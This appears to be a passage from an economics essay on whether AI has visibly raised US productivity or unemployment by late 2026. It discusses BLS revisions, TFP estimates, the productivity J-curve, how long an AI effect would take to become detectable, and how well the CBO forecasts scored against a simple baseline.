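The pattern was similar a year later. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported BLS's first estimate in November. BLS raised it to 4.9 percent in December, above the 4.5 percent economists had expected (Mutikani, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) describes the revised rate as the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, so BLS must also have lowered its original estimate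 for 2025. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the year, as output rose 2.6 percent and hours worked rose 0.2 percent.

Forecasters who judge AI's progress by single quarters of productivity data will often be misled. The December revision alone was 1.3 points at an annual rate, which adds only about 0.3 percent to the level of productivity.

Yearly estimates can be wrong too. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade. According to Ma, he reasoned that output had kept growing, with fourth-quarter GDP growth expected to be 3.7 percent, even though BLS had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running*, a blog post on BLS's annual figures, reports productivity growth of 2.2 percent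 for 2025, down from 3.0 percent in 2024. Brynjolfsson's estimate was therefore 0.5 points too high, but a forecast based on the past decade's average would have been 0.8 points too low.

Averages over several years are more reliable. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) reports that output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. It grew 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent from 1996 to 2004. The recent pace is well above the 2005 to 2022 average but only slightly above the average since 1947, which BLS puts at 2.2 percent. Someone who predicted in 2019 that productivity growth would return to its postwar average would have been nearly right without knowing anything about AI.

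### Why productivity growth rose

Productivity growth has been about one percentage point a year higher since 2023, and economists disagree about how much of the increase AI caused. In Li's breakdown, total factor productivity contributed 0.7 points a year, compared with 0.5 from 2005 to 2022. Extra equipment and more intensive use of workers and machines contributed 1.3 points, nearly double the earlier amount. The rest came from changes in workers' skills and experience.

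Only about 0.2 points of the speedup therefore came from TFP, where gains from using AI should mostly appear. If AI caused all of that, it would have raised TFP by about 0.7 percent in three and a half years. This is as much as Acemoglu forecast for ten years, but far less than the boom that AI company leaders describe. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, estimates that AI has added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both figures are uncertain, and 0.7 percent is an upper limit only if economists have measured TFP correctly.

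The quarterly TFP figures are volatile. The table gives annual growth rates from the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which adjusts TFP for utilization (how hard firms work their staff and machines).

| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Labor productivity | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Utilization | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
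| Adjusted TFP | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.1% | −2.2% |

Adjusted TFP fell 0.42 percent over these four quarters, after growing 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026. It fell about 1 percent in total over the last two quarters. Firms are unlikely to have lost that much know-how in half a year, so much of the decline is probably measurement error. The strong growth in the third quarter of 2025 may also partly reflect measurement error. The economist Ilian Mihov, whom Feng also interviewed, takes the decline more literally, as less output from the same workers and equipment, and sees no AI miracle in it.

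Weak hiring is a competing explanation. CSIS tested its argument about excess pandemic staff by comparing industries. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had held on to the most workers through 2021. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut back, whether or not CSIS also accounted for excess staff. The industry data end in 2024, so they miss the fastest growth in AI use.

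CSIS also compares the present with earlier productivity speedups. From 1995 to 2000, productivity accelerated while output grew about 5 percent a year, well above its normal 3 percent. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, productivity rose mainly because hours fell faster than output. CSIS considers the present closer to the second pattern. The latest figures for the year as a whole fit this, with output up 2.6 percent and hours hardly at all. The third quarter of 2026 looks more like the 1990s, with output growth of 4.9 percent, but one quarter is weak evidence of a change in pattern.

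AI investment could raise productivity before anyone uses the new capacity well, because each worker has more equipment. CSIS finds that capital input has been growing more slowly than it did from 2013 to 2019, while Li finds a larger contribution from capital and utilization. Both can be true, because capital's contribution to labor productivity growth depends on how fast capital grows relative to hours worked. Suppose capital grows 3 percent a year and accounts for a third of costs. If hours grow 1.5 percent, capital per hour grows 1.5 percent and adds 0.5 points to labor productivity growth. If hours grow only 0.2 percent, capital per hour grows 2.8 percent and adds about 0.9 points. Firms invest no more in the second case, so weak hiring may explain part of what looks like an investment boom.

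The business cycle and government policy could also explain part of the speedup. Fleming notes that productivity usually rises when output grows strongly, because firms operate closer to full capacity. He adds that in 2025 tariffs, immigration limits and a 10 percent cut in the federal workforce may have made employers reluctant or unable to hire. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far and that the speedup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They still expect AI's eventual effects to be large and lasting.

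Industry data partly support the view that AI is raising productivity growth, but the result depends on which industries are compared. Li finds that since 2024 professional services, where AI adoption is high, have raised their contribution to national productivity growth more than any other industry. The contributions of information, finance and education, which also use AI heavily, have not grown faster than before the pandemic.

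### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson expects the gains to come late. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have argued that a major new technology first lowers measured productivity and then raises it, so a graph of the change looks like the letter J. Sytsma points out that the national accounts treat much of firms' investment in redesigning work and retraining staff as a running cost, so hours go up but measured output doesn't.

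Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output. For two years it assigns four of them to redesigning its work around AI. AI raises the output of the other 96 by 3 percent in the second year, and everyone's output by 8 percent from the third year on.

| Year | Workers on the redesign | Units sold | Measured productivity growth | Growth if the redesign counted as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
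| 0 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 4 | 96 | −4.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.9 | +3.0% | +2.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 108 | +9.2% | +5.0% |

Measured growth is too low in the first year and too high in the third. Measured and actual productivity both rise 8 percent over the three years, so the J-curve affects only the timing of the measured gain. A forecaster who extended the third year's growth would greatly overestimate later growth.

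The J-curve can hide a large AI effect only if unmeasured investment keeps growing. If firms spent the same share of their time on redesign every year, measured productivity would be lower but grow at the normal rate. Hiding gains of one percentage point a year for three years would require unmeasured investment to rise by an amount equal to about 3 percent of business output. In the US that is roughly $700 billion a year, not much less than the AI industry's total capital spending in 2026. Nobody has measured whether firms are investing that much.

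Furman thinks companies are at different stages of adopting AI. Some have hired people to work out how to use it and are less productive for now, most use it very little, and perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it and gained a great deal. He expects labor productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, not to the 10 percent growth that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the economy was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase", while cautioning that several more periods of strong growth were needed to confirm it. That month Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" and that there might or might not be a J-curve. TFP then fell in the first half of 2026, which defenders of the J-curve argument could attribute to another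 wave of unmeasured investment. Because the argument can explain both strong and weak figures, it can't serve as a forecast until its defenders say when the harvest should appear and how large it should be.

### Unemployment and participation

In January 2026, CBO forecast that the US unemployment rate would rise from 4.4 percent to 4.6 percent by the end of the year, a more pessimistic view than that of other forecasters, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters*. By November the rate had instead fallen to 4.0 percent, 0.6 points below CBO's forecast. A forecast of no change would have missed by 0.4 points so far.

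The low rate does not show that the job market is strong. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. If all of them had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would be about 4.6 percent. The participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 61.8 percent (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026).

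If AI led people to give up looking for work, a forecaster who mentioned only unemployment could be right about the damage while the unemployment rate still looked healthy. The rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking. The labor force participation rate can reveal this effect, but an aging population lowers it too. The fall in participation that economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect under rapid AI progress works out to about 0.3 percentage points a year. A monthly change of 0.1 points, as in November, is too small to show whether AI or aging caused it.

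Economists disagree about whether hiring is weak because employers don't want more workers or because they can't find them. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy is near full employment and that a shrinking labor force limits hiring. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the report "shockingly weak" and said companies are neither hiring nor firing much. If workers were scarce, employers would normally compete for them by raising pay. Hourly wages rose only 3 percent over the year, less than the 3.7 percent rise in prices, which favors Long's view. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that hourly compensation, which also includes benefits, rose 4.2 percent.

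Lower immigration explains some of the slowdown in job growth. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over the previous three months. With almost no net immigration, he said, this was enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising.

CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025), published a year before CBO first adjusted its productivity projections for AI, also projected that job growth would fall from 187,000 a month in 2024 to 58,000 in 2026. The actual average for 2026 is 71,000. Weak job growth alone is therefore poor evidence that AI is replacing workers, although job growth in 2025, at about 15,000 a month, was far below CBO's forecast of 90,000.

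Labor's share of income might be more informative. Workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This would fit a forecast that AI shifts income toward the owners of capital. But the share also fell in the early 2000s, long before generative AI, and forecasters missed that decline because they expected the share to return to its historical average.

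Amodei's lower figure of 10 percent unemployment is six points above the current rate, or about 10 million more people out of work. Unemployment has not moved toward that figure in the first 18 months, but the forecast runs until May 2030. Amodei said only that AI "could" raise unemployment this far, so a low rate in 2030 would not prove him wrong.

### When an AI effect would become visible

A rough calculation shows how long economists might have to wait. Suppose that in any single year productivity growth is typically 1.25 percentage points above or below its trend for reasons unrelated to AI, and that these deviations are independent. Averaged over *n* years, they shrink to 1.25/√*n*. If an AI effect has to be at least twice that size before economists accept it as real, then:

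Years needed = (2 × 1.25 / AI effect)²

| AI effect on yearly productivity growth | Years needed | Visible by, if the full effect began in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 625 | Never, in practice |
| 0.3 points | 69 | 2095 |
| 0.6 points | 17 | 2043 |
| 1.0 points | 6 | 2032 |
| 1.5 points | 3 | Late 2028 |
| 3.0 points | Less than 1 | Late 2026 |

The figure of 1.25 points for ordinary fluctuations is an assumption. If they were half as large, each effect would take a quarter as long to detect, and an effect of 0.6 points would be detectable in just over four years.

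The results agree with the 1990s experience, when productivity growth rose by about 1.5 percentage points from 1997. The rule implies that economists needed data through about 1999 to be confident of the increase, and the San Francisco Fed's model still gave inconclusive results with data through 1997.

The rule also suggests that the recent speedup is not yet firmly established. After three and a half years, an increase has to be about 1.3 points a year to count, and Li's figures show 1.0. The San Francisco Fed reaches a similar conclusion. Using data through 2025, its model gives a 57 percent probability of a high-growth period based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. The bank notes that labor productivity also gave the stronger signal in the mid-1990s, just before the boom became obvious, but it does not report how often the same signal appeared and then faded.

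Proving that productivity growth has sped up would not prove that AI was the cause. The three past shifts in productivity growth came 23 and 9 years apart, so growth will probably change for some other reason while researchers wait until 2043 to detect a small AI effect. National data alone can therefore test only forecasts of large effects, roughly a percentage point a year or more. Testing forecasts of smaller effects requires comparing firms, industries or countries that use AI to different degrees.

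Central bankers have to set interest rates before they can be certain of AI's effects. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, argued in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that they should look for early indicators in the data and in what businesses report. If AI's effect were large, it could show up in unemployment sooner than in productivity. CBO's two-year unemployment forecasts are usually off by about one percentage point, so a rise to 10 percent would stand out within months, although economists would still have to rule out an ordinary recession.

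### Whether "no large effect yet" took skill

Many economists predicted in 2023 and 2024 that AI would have no large effect on the national economy within a few years. So far they have been right, since unemployment is low and growth is within its usual range. But the baseline predicts the same, so the forecast has zero skill however accurate it is.

CBO's forecasts differed from the baseline, so they allow a small test. For unemployment, the baseline is the rate when CBO made its forecast, and for the other rows it is the 2024 pace.

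| Outcome | Date of forecast | CBO | Baseline | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs added per month, 2025 | January 2025 | 90,000 | 187,000 | 15,000 |
| Jobs added per month, 2026 | January 2025 | 58,000 | 187,000 | 71,000 |
| GDP growth over 2026 | January 2025 | 1.8% | 2.3% | About 2.6% a year over three quarters |
| Unemployment at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

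CBO was much better than the baseline on jobs, with a skill of about 0.87 over the two years, but worse on growth and unemployment. It forecast that hiring would slow, but not that productivity would make up the difference. Two years and four outcomes are too few to establish skill. CBO's forecast would become more accurate than the baseline only if fourth-quarter GDP growth were about 0.3 percent or lower.

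A 2022 forecast that productivity would keep growing at its 2005 to 2022 trend of 1.5 percent a year would have been about one percentage point too low for the years since. A forecast made that year that AI would speed up productivity growth would probably have been more accurate, even if weak hiring was the true cause of the faster growth.

Some forecasts that AI would have no large economic effect were more informative than others. A person who expected no effect because AI progress would soon stall was right about the economy but wrong about the technology. Benjamin Todd expected capabilities to improve quickly and GDP to stay close to its trend, whereas simply extending the GDP trend predicts only the second. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey also forecast growth close to trend, even under rapid AI progress. AI has since proved major theorems and taken on week-long software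 tasks, while national growth has stayed within its normal range. Todd and the surveyed economists were right about the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects over this period, but their forecasts for 2030 depend on how long that gap lasts.
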